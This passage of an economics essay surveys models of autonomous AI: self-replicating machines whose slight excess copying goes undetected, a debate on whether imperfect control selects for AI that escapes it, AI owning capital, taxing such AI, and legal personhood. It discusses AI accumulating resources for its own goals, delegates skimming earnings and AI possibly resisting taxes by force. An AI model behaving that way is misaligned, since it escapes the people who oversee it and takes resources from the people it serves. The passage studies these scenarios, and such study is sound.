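Boudry and Friederich's reply applies only partly to Ely and Szentes's model, which it wasn't written to address. A dog breeder decides how many litters each dog has, but the firms in the model can only cut off a machine's power, and the machine's software determines how many copies it makes with the power it gets. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, these machines are already partly feral. Their reply is therefore an objection to the assumption that anyone would build such machines, not to the reasoning that follows from it.

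Boudry and Friederich also point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite fierce competition, thanks to regulation, liability and customers who cared about safety. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But customers and courts can react to an airliner crash because it is obvious. When a machine builds 0.1 percent too many machines, there is no accident for them to react to.

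Researchers debated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 whether people can breed AI safely without understanding how it works. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments, and they worry about both. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Unlike the traits farmers bred into animals, the intelligence that developers select for in AI might help it escape.

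Boudry objected that AI remains domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that developers judge complex systems by their outward behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. That is true, but most of the breeders' mistakes were visible and they had time to correct them. Ely and Szentes's deviants pass because their outward behavior is almost normal, so their model gives some support to Müller and colleagues on this point, even though its machines aren't intelligent enough to deceive anyone.

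The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control of AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### What the welfare theorems require

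Two theorems formally support economists' confidence in competition. The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The second states that, under further conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. Plans to tax the gains from AI and pay them out to everyone often rely on similar reasoning. Ely and Szentes show that the first theorem fails when buyers can't tell what software they are buying.

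Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists what the first theorem needs once AI systems have some autonomy. An AI system in this framework can be a tool, a delegate, an "agent" whose welfare counts because it directs itself, or a "welfare subject" whose welfare counts on other grounds, such as consciousness. The list has seven conditions:

- Institutions settle whose welfare counts before trading begins.
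- Markets price the rights that matter to people's autonomy, or the law assigns or protects them.
- Delegates choose what their principals would have chosen, if necessary because someone has corrected for the difference.
- Nobody can manipulate other people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation.
- Buyers can verify quality, origin, liability and alignment.
- Everyone takes prices as given.
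- Everyone whose welfare counts could always be made slightly better off by a small change in what they buy.

The proof is then the textbook one, with rights added to the list of goods. If another allocation made somebody better off and nobody worse off, its bundles would cost more in total at equilibrium prices than the current ones. But production already has the highest value possible at those prices, so the economy can't supply them. The theorem reduces to the classical one if every AI system is a tool, rights don't vary and verification is complete.

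The condition on delegates assumes a correction that makes the delegate choose well, but doesn't show the owner how to find one. Perrier also bounds the owner's loss without this correction. If a delegate's valuation of every affordable option is within $50 of its owner's, the option it picks is worth at most $100 less to the owner than the best one, because the delegate can overvalue its pick by $50 and undervalue the best option by $50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's unlimited losses are consistent with this bound, since they arise when the gap between the two valuations has no limit.

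If one of the theorem's conditions fails, the outcome is no longer guaranteed to be efficient, but it still may be. An efficient outcome may also be terrible for people, depending on whose welfare counts. Ely and Szentes's zero-consumption economy is inefficient because only people's consumption counts in it. If the machines' welfare also counted, and consisted of making copies, the same economy could be efficient, since giving people anything would mean fewer machines.

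In a second paper under the same main title, Perrier (2026) turns to the second theorem. Some of its conditions repeat the earlier ones, but redistribution raises new problems. Suppose a government pays $1,000 to everyone whose welfare counts, including some AI systems. A system that copies itself before the payment could collect twice, so the government needs a rule about which copies count. Sellers might also manipulate people's preferences after the money arrives and before they spend it, so the plan would no longer lead to the outcome its designers chose. Payments cannot replace some rights, so the law has to protect those rights directly. If an AI system's preferences change with the context, there must also be a stable rule for deciding which of its preferences count.

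These conditions are necessary only for the standard way of supporting an outcome with prices, and only for outcomes that institutions can verify. Perrier doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to fail or how much harm a failure would do. The papers are mostly useful as a checklist for anyone who cites the welfare theorems to argue for leaving an AI economy to markets and transfers.

Perrier's bound implies that a slightly wrong delegate does only slight harm. This is consistent with Ely and Szentes's result because the bound covers a single choice, whereas the errors in Ely and Szentes's model multiply. In the earlier example, people lose only 1 percent of the consumption goods from a machine with a 1 percent excess in the first round, so a test of that one machine would reveal very little wrong.

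## What happens when AI systems use resources for themselves?

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines that spend output on extra copies of themselves are malfunctioning, because only people are supposed to consume. Anton Korinek's framework from 2018 and 2019 doesn't make that assumption and uses the same equations for people and machines. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) starts with a visitor from another galaxy who sees people carrying little black boxes and constantly checking them. The visitor couldn't easily tell who controls whom, and would probably see two types of moderately intelligent entities living in symbiosis.

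### People and machines in the same equations

Economists ordinarily use different words for similar facts about people and machines. Korinek uses one set of words for both.

| | People, ordinarily | Machines, ordinarily | Either one, in Korinek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they receive | Consumption | Investment | Absorption, x |
| What they supply | Labor | Capital services | Factor services |
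| What describes their behavior | Preferences | Technology | A rule equivalent to preferences |
| How their numbers change | Population growth | Investment less wear | A growth function, G(x) |

Absorption means the resources that a person or machine uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, adding that the economic function is the same. Next year's stock of either type is

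N′ = G(x)·N

Suppose a machine needs 2 units of output a year for power, repairs and its eventual replacement. If each machine gets exactly that, G is 1 and the stock stays constant, so 2 is the machine's subsistence level. If each gets more, the stock grows. N measures ability as well as numbers, so building a better machine or sending a person to school also counts as growth.

Korinek (2019) points out in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* that familiar models are special cases of this setup. The usual equation for capital is one such growth rule, and a constant human population is another.

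Production and market clearing take one line each:

Y = F(Aʰ·Lʰ, Aᵐ·Lᵐ, T)

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

L is the work supplied by people (h) or machines (m), and A is how productive that work is. T is an input nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. X is the output each group absorbs, and people and machines together absorb everything the economy produces. Unlike the household's budget in a growth model, these equations don't specify who owns the machines or who decides how much output goes into them.

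### When machines support people and when they displace them

Suppose the economy's output is energy and a person needs 1 unit to live. A machine that uses 2 units and adds 1 leaves everyone else with 1 unit less, so the economy can support one person fewer. If the machine adds 3 units instead, 1 unit is left over, enough for another person. (This ignores whatever the person produces.)

How much a machine adds also depends on how crowded the economy already is, because the amount of land is fixed. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, works this out for a case in which machines can replace people completely:

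Y = T^α·(Aʰ·Lʰ + Aᵐ·Lᵐ)^(1−α)

Write s for the subsistence level of each type. Starting from an economy with only people, machines leave room for fewer people if

(1 − α)·Aᵐ/sᵐ < Aʰ/sʰ

and for more people if the inequality runs the other way. If α, land's share of income, is one half, a machine must produce twice as much as a person for each unit it absorbs before it helps. It isn't enough for the machine to match a person, because people live partly on the rent from land, while a machine has to cover its upkeep out of what it adds.

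For example, let α be one half and T be 1, let people and machines each need 0.01 units of output a year, and let one machine do the work of three people. These are some of the combinations that could last indefinitely:

| People | Machines | Output | Absorbed by people | Absorbed by machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 11,250 | 3,750 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 5,000 | 21,180 | 261.8 | 50 | 211.8 |
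| 0 | 30,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Korinek calls the curve through all such combinations the absorption frontier. In this example, the first 3,750 machines make room for 1,250 more people, and beyond that, adding machines leaves room for fewer people. If a machine did only one person's work, the frontier would be a straight line on which every machine displaced one person.

In the model, output is highest when there are no people. Korinek calls it a fallacy that a machine-only economy would have no customers. Machines that need power and spare parts provide demand for them, and markets clear as long as somebody or something absorbs the output. A machine-only economy is therefore feasible in the model, but this does not show that it is likely.

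The combination with 11,250 people is the most the economy can support, and it depends on people owning the land. An hour of human work there earns a third of what a person needs for that hour. People use 112.5 units, and wages cover 37.5 of them while rent on the land covers the other 75. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, guarantees that people can find something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on.

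Technical progress in this economy greatly benefits people who own land but is ruinous for people who live on their wages. If a machine could do the work of 30 people instead of three, wages would cover about 3 percent of a person's needs, while the total land rent could support about 77,600 people.

### The Malthusian race

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until people have only enough to survive. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) applies this argument to a world of people and independent AI systems. It assumes that people can't, or don't, assert ownership over the AI.

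People and AI systems each have one technology for producing goods and another for turning goods into more of themselves. AI is improving at both. The computing power a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two years, so the same spending builds more and more machines, while turning food and housing into another generation of people works much as it always has. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that AI eventually outcompetes people unless someone intervenes.

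At first, people would gain from trading with AI systems, which would mostly want things that people have little direct use for, such as silicon. Programmers and owners of intellectual property would do especially well. Later, as AI systems multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy until people on ordinary incomes couldn't afford them. The human population could then fall without anyone starving, if more and more people decided against having children because of the cost of space and education.

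Korinek's slides on Malthus state the long-run result formally. If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and human numbers fall toward zero, with three exceptions:

- People keep all the rent from the fixed factors, because AI systems have no property rights.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human necessities.
- Human labor remains essential for something that AI systems can't do without.

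The exception about fixed factors looks hard to satisfy, since people and data centers both need energy. The exception about human labor resembles the bottlenecks in growth models, except that the human labor has to be essential to producing something the machines themselves need. A job that only people can do for other people, such as live performance, would not qualify.

The supply of resources may not be fixed, either. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that AI might lift one resource limit after another, since people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that reaches Earth from the sun. Energy use could therefore grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. If it doubled every five years, it would reach the limit in about 50 years, and any additional energy would have to come from space.

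The Malthusian assumption also applies differently to machines and people. People in rich countries have grown richer for two centuries without multiplying to the point of subsistence, partly because they chose to have fewer children. Machines that earn more than they cost will keep multiplying only if someone, or the machines themselves, keeps reinvesting the surplus. A human owner could spend it on something else, so the assumption about ownership matters a great deal.

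### Land, energy and a guaranteed income

Korinek and Stiglitz consider slowing or stopping AI but doubt it would work, because progress might have to stop well short of the dangerous point. They add that a graduate student in a garage might build the first superhuman AI. That seems less plausible now that training a leading model takes an enormous data center.

Korinek lists three other policies. One is to pay everyone a subsistence income, which would have to rise with the prices of what people need. An income that buys 100 units of energy today would buy only 10 if the price of energy rose tenfold.

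Another option is a human "reservation", in which people hold rights to land and other scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz would forbid people to sell these rights to AI systems. Otherwise impatient owners would be tempted to sell, especially since AI systems could earn more from the resources and so outbid other people. For resources that get used up, such as energy, people would need a permanent right to a yearly supply. In the worked example, reserving all the land for people keeps the population at 11,250, while reserving about 31 percent keeps it at 5,000. The drawback of such a ban is that people can't sell even when selling would make them better off. The ban would also have to be enforced against AI systems that might take the resources without buying them.

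The remaining policy is to steer technology toward uses that help people. A government could also raise money by taxing land rent. Korinek and Stiglitz note that this doesn't harm incentives, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

### Investment, consumption or a running cost?

If an AI system buys electricity for its own ends, statisticians have to classify the purchase. National accounts divide all products between intermediate use and final use (van de Ven, 2022). Intermediate products, such as the flour a bakery buys, go into making something else, and statisticians subtract them from output to avoid counting them twice. Final products include what households consume and what firms invest in.

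Suppose a power company sells $100 of electricity, $60 of it to households and $40 to an AI company, and the AI company sells $100 of services to households. Household consumption and GDP are both $160. The AI system that runs the AI company then starts buying another $10 of electricity for its own purposes. The AI company's profit falls by $10, so its owners have $10 less to spend, and households buy $10 less electricity.

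| How statisticians record the $10 | Human consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A running cost of the company | $150 | $150 |
| Investment, such as training a new model | $150 | $160 |
| Consumption by the AI system | $150 | $160 |

Under today's rules, the $10 of electricity would most likely count as a running cost, because neither a corporation nor its software can consume. It would count as investment if the electricity went into making software that the company would use for years.

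When AI systems buy resources for themselves, GDP falls along with human consumption only if the purchase counts as a running cost. Korinek complains that the accounts severely understate how much AI absorbs, because firms record most of it as this kind of intermediate spending. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure what machines use, but leaving this spending out also keeps GDP closer to what people get. If AI systems mostly invested, or if the law recognized them as consumers, GDP could keep rising while people became poorer. Statisticians don't offer GDP as a measure of welfare, and the United Nations' *Consolidated List of Recommendations* for updating the accounts has a heading for well-being and sustainability. The simplest remedy is to look at household consumption, which the accounts already report separately.

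Korinek divided American GDP this way for the second quarter of 2018. Human absorption, meaning consumption, was 68 percent, machine absorption, meaning investment, was 18 percent, and government spending, which Korinek classes as shared, was 17 percent. The total exceeds 100 percent because the United States imports more than it exports. The division is crude because investment includes houses, which people live in, and much of the rest goes to equipment that makes things for people.

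The same division gives a lopsided picture of 2026. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the first official estimate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government later raised this to 4.3 percent. In the first estimate, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent, while housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the fall in housing to high mortgage rates, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, to data centers squeezing out home building. Both could be right if borrowing for data centers pushes up interest rates. Either way, firms run by people ordered the equipment because they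 expected to profit from it, so the increase in resources going to machines is not evidence that machines chose to use them.

Real growth also depends on whose purchases statisticians use to adjust for inflation, so Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, calls growth "entity-specific". Suppose total spending rises by 5 percent, the prices of what people buy rise by 3 percent, and the prices of what machines use, such as chips, fall by 10 percent. Real growth is then about 2 percent measured in human goods and about 17 percent measured in machine goods. Korinek estimated in the Darden interview that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy almost stagnated.

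### Is this only bookkeeping?

A tractor uses diesel, and calling that use "absorption" doesn't change how much diesel the farmer buys. Korinek's own work contains an example that supports this objection. At the point on the frontier with the most people, machines earn exactly their upkeep and people get everything else. Korinek notes that one can say either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". Every price and quantity is the same under both descriptions, so the choice between them is a matter of bookkeeping.

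The descriptions differ at other points on the frontier. With 5,000 people and 21,180 machines, machines collect most of the rent from the land and use it to maintain more machines. A model in which households receive all the income can represent this only by assuming that households have a strange preference for spending nearly everything on machines. How AI is classified can also affect policy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an AI that spends on its own goals, and note that their advice on taxing its capital would change if the government could tax that spending directly.

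The objection is stronger when it targets what the framework leaves unexplained. The frontier shows which combinations are possible but doesn't predict where an economy will end up. Korinek lists some factors that could move an economy toward the machine end, including AI systems that save more patiently than people, clever delegates that keep for themselves part of what they earn for their owners, and outright force. But the list doesn't establish how strong these factors are.

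In 2018, Korinek described several trends as consistent with the rise of AI systems that use resources for themselves, including expensive programmers, costly land in Silicon Valley, a falling labor share and more saving by technology firms. These trends don't show that such systems are emerging, because they would also appear if people were simply investing in a profitable technology. Korinek suggests that big technology companies may be early examples, because they absorb a lot of resources and their shareholders have limited control, but people still own the shares.

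### Machines without wants

Another objection is that machines have no final ends. A data center uses electricity because somebody wants an answer from a chatbot, and if nobody wanted anything, there would be no reason to run it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that people will still have wants and use markets to satisfy some of them, and that AI agents will make those markets cheaper to use.

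Korinek replies that a system can absorb resources without having consciousness or a soul. A computer virus, for example, uses processor time to copy itself without wanting anything. In Korinek's equations, the growth function plays the role of a utility function, so it doesn't matter whether a machine that multiplies wants to. Korinek also offers a definition from evolutionary psychology, in which agents are constructs of our own minds and we attribute goals to things because that helps us predict what they will do.

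Korinek also cites an argument by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any final goal. This argument doesn't answer the objection, since it presupposes a final goal. It also doesn't apply to a program that does one job on request and then stops. The virus example is a better reply, because it requires only that something in the system's design or surroundings keeps directing resources into more copies.

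The lack of final ends is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary data center competes with people on its own behalf, but it doesn't rule out a machine economy. It also makes such an economy look worse, because machines that feel and want nothing would use up the land and energy without anyone being better off. If they had wants or experiences, it would at least be debatable whether their gains made up for people's losses.

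## What happens when AI owns the capital?

Korinek's framework leaves open who decides how much output goes to machines. An AI system that owned capital in its own name would make part of that decision, and its share of the decision would grow if its wealth grew faster than people's. According to an old result in growth theory, which owners end up wealthiest in the long run depends on how patient they are.

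### The most patient owner

A family's discount rate measures how strongly it prefers consuming now to consuming later. A family with a discount rate of 5 percent a year will keep adding to its savings only if they earn more than 5 percent. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, considered families that live forever and differ in their discount rates. Those with rates below the interest rate keep raising their spending until more money would add nothing to their happiness, while those with rates above it run down their capital and borrow until they can barely live. Ramsey conjectured that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

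Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this in which nobody can borrow. In the only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Suppose an AI owner has a discount rate of 1 percent and people have a rate of 5 percent, in an economy that still needs workers, so that each additional machine earns less than the last. Once the return falls to 5 percent, people stop adding to their savings, but the AI keeps adding machines. This pushes the return below 5 percent, and people start spending their savings. In the end, the return is 1 percent and the AI owns all the capital.

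Becker's proof covers only the steady state and doesn't show that an economy would reach it. In models where households make decisions once per period, capital can cycle or fluctuate chaotically forever, and impatient households can keep regaining some wealth. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that in a model where time runs continuously, the most patient household owns everything after some finite date.

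In a fully automated economy, the return doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so less patient owners can keep getting richer while their share shrinks. With log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption is worth the same, an owner's wealth grows at the return minus the owner's discount rate. If capital earns 10 percent, human wealth grows at 5 percent a year and AI wealth at 9 percent. An AI that starts with 1 percent of all wealth has 1 unit for every 99 that people have, and it draws level when

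e^(0.04·t) = 99

which takes about 115 years. Its share reaches 99 percent after another 115. If the gap were 1 percentage point instead of 4, each step would take about 460 years.

By the time AI owned half of everything in this example, people would be about 300 times as rich as when they started. A falling share would matter mainly because it would reduce people's influence and let AI outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as land.

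An AI may not be more patient than a person, since intelligence doesn't guarantee patience and developers might train systems to care only about the task at hand. But the result depends on the most patient owner, so one AI with a very low discount rate would be enough to produce it, provided the AI could own property. A very patient foundation run by humans would have the same effect.

Trammell and Patel give a longer list of what it takes to end up owning an automated economy. The winners start out rich, save a lot, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. The Kelly rule gives the right amount of risk by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. More cautious investors fall behind, and bolder ones eventually go bust. Trammell and Patel have human investors in mind, but an AI could plausibly meet every condition except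 starting out rich. Heirs have periodically squandered human fortunes, whereas Trammell and Patel suggest that it may be much easier to get an AI to commit to a policy than to get a person to do so.

They also expect anyone with a given budget to be able to buy the same AI investment advice, in which case human owners wouldn't be worse investors. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues, however, that people wouldn't stay in charge by default even if they owned all the capital at the start.

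Trammell and Patel propose, among other measures, a minimum rate of spending, like the 5 percent of assets that American foundations must spend each year, but set high enough to stop the biggest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. They note that some people might try to pass off investment as spending. An AI that owned capital could do this easily, because a data center it built for its own use could count as either.

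### Taxing an AI that owns everything

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the effect of AI on taxation into two stages. In the first, labor loses its value, but people still own the capital and do the consuming. In the second, an AI entity owns all the capital and decides how much to spend and invest, while people own nothing and live on tax revenue.

Output is AK, as in the growth models with full automation, except that A now includes the capital left over at the end of the year. If A is 1.25, each unit of capital becomes 1.25 units. The AI then spends d units per unit of capital on its own goals. This spending does nothing for people, and the government can't tax it. The government takes a fraction τ of what is left and gives it to people to consume, and the AI reinvests the rest:

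K′ = (1 − τ)·(A − d)·K

The AI has log utility over its own spending and a discount factor γ, so if γ is 0.96, spending next year counts for 96 percent as much as spending now. Its problem then reduces to choosing d to maximize

ln d + [γ/(1 − γ)]·ln(A − d)

The first term is the value of spending now, and the second is the value of having more capital in every later year. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = (1 − γ)A, so the AI spends a share 1 − γ of output. The tax rate drops out because it scales down the AI's future capital by the same proportion whatever the AI does. If the AI didn't have log utility, a higher tax could make it spend either more or less.

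The government has a similar problem. A higher tax feeds people now but leaves less capital to tax later. If people discount the future by a factor β, the government maximizes

ln τ + [β/(1 − β)]·ln(1 − τ)

and the best rate is τ = 1 − β. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. The rate depends only on human patience, however productive the capital is and whatever the AI wants.

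Take A = 1.25 and β = γ = 0.96, so that the best tax is 4 percent. For each unit of capital, the year goes as follows:

| | AI owns the capital, 4% tax | AI owns the capital, no tax | People own the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spends on its own goals | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| People consume | 0.048 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reinvested | 1.152 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Growth of capital | 15.2% | 20% | 20% |

In the first year, people under the tax consume only 4 percent less than they would as owners. But their capital base grows more slowly because it has to support the AI's spending as well as theirs, and after 50 years they consume about one-eighth as much as owners would. They would still be consuming well over a thousand times what they started with. (That depends on half a century of constant returns with no shortage of land or energy, so it isn't a forecast.)

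The 4 percent tax rate is also heavier than it sounds, because it applies to the capital itself as well as the year's earnings. A unit of capital earns 0.25 in a year and people receive 0.048, so the tax takes about 19 percent of income.

The best rate rises if people care more about keeping their consumption even over time. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. It is 1 with log utility, but Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 more realistic. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the best rate is about 11 percent, because people know they will be much richer later and so consume more now. At that rate, they consume about 0.127 per unit of capital, and the capital grows at about 7 percent a year. At a rate of one-sixth, they would consume 0.2 and the capital would stop growing.

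In this model, the patience that lets an AI take over the capital stock also makes it a better source of revenue, if people can tax it. If the AI were less patient, with a γ of 0.90, it would spend 0.125 per unit of capital instead of 0.05, and with the same 4 percent tax the capital would grow at only 8 percent a year.

### Reversing the usual advice on capital taxes

Economists commonly advise governments not to tax the normal return to capital, the minimum return investors need to invest. A tax on this return compounds. If capital earns 10 percent a year and the government takes half of that, a dollar saved for 30 years grows to $4.32 instead of $17.45, so the saver loses three-quarters of what the money could have bought. A constant tax on consumption takes the same fraction whether people spend now or in 30 years, so it doesn't discourage saving.

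Korinek and Lockwood keep this advice for their first stage. They show that a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The swap still works when labor is worthless, because the people who own the capital eventually spend what it earns. They make an exception if evasion or other practical problems limit how high the consumption tax can go.

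In the second stage, the consumption tax can't reach the AI's wealth because the AI never buys anything that counts as human consumption. Since people also have no other income to tax, the government has to tax the capital, including its normal return, and accept slower growth. A tax on computing hardware, which would needlessly discourage investment in the first stage, becomes a main source of revenue in the second, so the right policy for a data center depends on who owns it and what they do with the proceeds.

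Corporate taxes already apply to non-human legal entities, but they wouldn't be enough, because deductions for depreciation and interest together exempt most of the normal return. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe AI systems that run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit. They would extend the tax to everything such a system accumulates.

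The usual advice against taxing capital rests partly on two papers from the mid-1980s, by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, which concluded that the tax on capital should eventually fall to zero. *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (Straub and Werning, 2020) found that this doesn't follow even from the papers' own models. In Judd's model, capitalists save and don't work, and workers spend everything they get. If the government cares only about the workers and the capitalists' elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below 1, the best tax on capital rises over time, and it approaches 100 percent of wealth if the government has no other spending to pay for. If the elasticity is above 1, the tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries.

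With log utility, the long-run tax on wealth in Judd's model is 1 − β, the same as Korinek and Lockwood's rate, even though the owners in Judd's model are human. So the case for taxing an AI owner depends on giving the owner's welfare no weight and having no better way to reach the owner's wealth, rather than on the owner being an AI.

### Who sets the tax?

In the growth models, people control the economy by owning its capital. In this model, the AI decides how to use the capital, how much to invest and what to spend on itself, and people can influence the economy only through the government. The AI takes the tax rate as given and pays the tax. It doesn't hide capital, move it abroad or lobby for a lower rate. The model doesn't cover whether an AI could legally own assets or resist the tax by force.

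The power to tax is valuable in this model. In the example, people who own no capital but can levy the 4 percent tax forever are as well off over time as people who own 36 percent of the capital and can't tax the AI. (The equivalent share is β^(1/(1−β)), or 0.96²⁵.) But if the government could no longer collect the tax, people would go from the first column of the table to the second.

Korinek and Lockwood offer three readings of the AI entity:

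- A few AI companies end up with most of the capital, and their human owners are so rich that more consumption is worth almost nothing to them.
- AI systems pursue goals of their own, such as accumulating resources and building infrastructure.
- A government or nonprofit runs the AI to benefit people.

Only the second case describes AI as a full owner. In the first, AI is still capital, and any resistance to the tax would come from billionaires. In the third, no tax is needed. Korinek and Lockwood note that such an AI should spend nothing on its own goals and give people the share 1 − β of its resources each year. In the example, people receive 0.05 per unit of capital and growth is 20 percent, the same as if people owned everything. The same formula applies in all three cases, but how easily people could collect the money differs a lot.

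In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a response to an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) separates a version of the second stage in which people still control the AI from one in which they don't. In the first version, Weinzierl worries less than Korinek and Lockwood do about taxing capital, because output would be so abundant that discouraging some investment would hardly matter. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever theorists advise. Weinzierl thinks voters may want these taxes because they make the economic system seem legitimate, and that this legitimacy could be worth more than the lost efficiency.

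In the other version, Weinzierl asks why the AI would "allow" people to tax it, and doubts that taxation would mean much once AI had gone so far beyond them. If taxation were possible, Weinzierl agrees that harvesting is the right way to think about it. The question of why the AI would allow the tax seems the most important objection to the model as a description of AI with its own goals. The tax formula is correct given the assumptions, but it is odd for an AI to control every factory and still pay whatever rate people choose, and the model doesn't explain how this would come about.

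Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments or citizens take stakes in AI companies early, through sovereign wealth funds or shares for everyone. They think this might slow the move to the second stage. In the example, people who started with a 10 percent stake and were as patient as the AI would still have 10 percent a century later. Impatient people would gradually spend their stake, as in Becker's model. A public fund that limits withdrawals could prevent this, but like the tax, it would depend on courts and governments.

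### AI as employer

Humans have no jobs in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, but in an economy that still needed human labor, an AI that owned capital would also be an employer. Hadfield and Koh report that the last of OpenAI's five stages of AI development is AI systems that can "function as entire entities". Such a system might manage people on behalf of human shareholders. If it owned the firm itself, it would be the principal and the people it managed would be its delegates.

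As long as machines can't do people's jobs, a patient AI owner would be good for wages. In the earlier example, the AI has a discount rate of 1 percent and people have a rate of 5 percent. If capital's share of income is 40 percent and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the AI builds more capital than people would have built for themselves, so workers have more equipment and earn about 40 percent more. Their wages alone are about 5 percent higher than the total income they would have had from working and owning the smaller capital stock, after replacing worn-out capital. But because they own no capital, their income depends entirely on being able to sell their work.

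Full automation removes this benefit, because the cost of equivalent machines then caps the wage, and an AI employer might pay less than the cap. Suppose a machine that could do the job costs $30 an hour and the worker's best alternative is worth $12 an hour. If many employers compete for the worker, they bid the wage up toward $30. A single employer, or a group of AI employers that coordinate, needs to offer only slightly more than $12. The best alternative might be a job at a human-owned firm, self-employment or living on a government payment. For a person with none of these, it could be worth close to nothing.

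Pay also depends on whether the employer can observe effort. The shop manager in the earlier example averaged $16,000, but would have earned $12,000 if the owner could have observed effort. An AI employer that monitored every keystroke could pay the lower amount, and could cut pay to $8,000 if the manager's alternative job disappeared. Without monitoring, the manager would still average $16,000, because the bonus has to make hard work worthwhile whatever the alternatives are.

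A human employer with the same information and the same lack of competition would pay equally little. But when a human-owned firm saves $4,000 on the manager's pay, its shareholders receive the money and can spend it or pay tax on it. If an AI owns the firm, no person receives the money unless the government taxes the AI's capital.

Weinzierl doubts that a universal basic income would be enough for people who lose their careers, and suggests subsidizing work, including work that pays little but matters to the person doing it. If an AI were the only employer, it could keep much of the subsidy by paying lower wages. A worker whose alternative is worth $12 an hour would accept a wage of $7 if the subsidy were $5. An unconditional payment avoids this problem because people keep it even if they turn the job down.

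## Would property rights protect people in an economy run by AI?

In the previous models, AI systems that own property pay their taxes and never take what belongs to others. For such an economy to exist, the law would have to let AI own property, which it doesn't today. AI systems would also have to respect people's property, even if they became strong enough to ignore the courts. And people would have to keep actual control of their property as well as legal title to it.

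### Can an AI own property?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe the current legal position in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An AI system has no rights or duties and is the property of whoever creates it, like any other software. Its owner may copy, change or delete it, and courts and police will enforce the owner's right to do so. The system can't make an enforceable contract, and the owner can keep anything the system earns.

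Some American states have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something related, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a study of the bills. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, and North Dakota followed in 2023. That year, Bloomberg Law wrote in *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) that AI "has no desire to buy property or sue anyone anytime soon". *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) barred government bodies from recognizing AI, plants, animals, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons.

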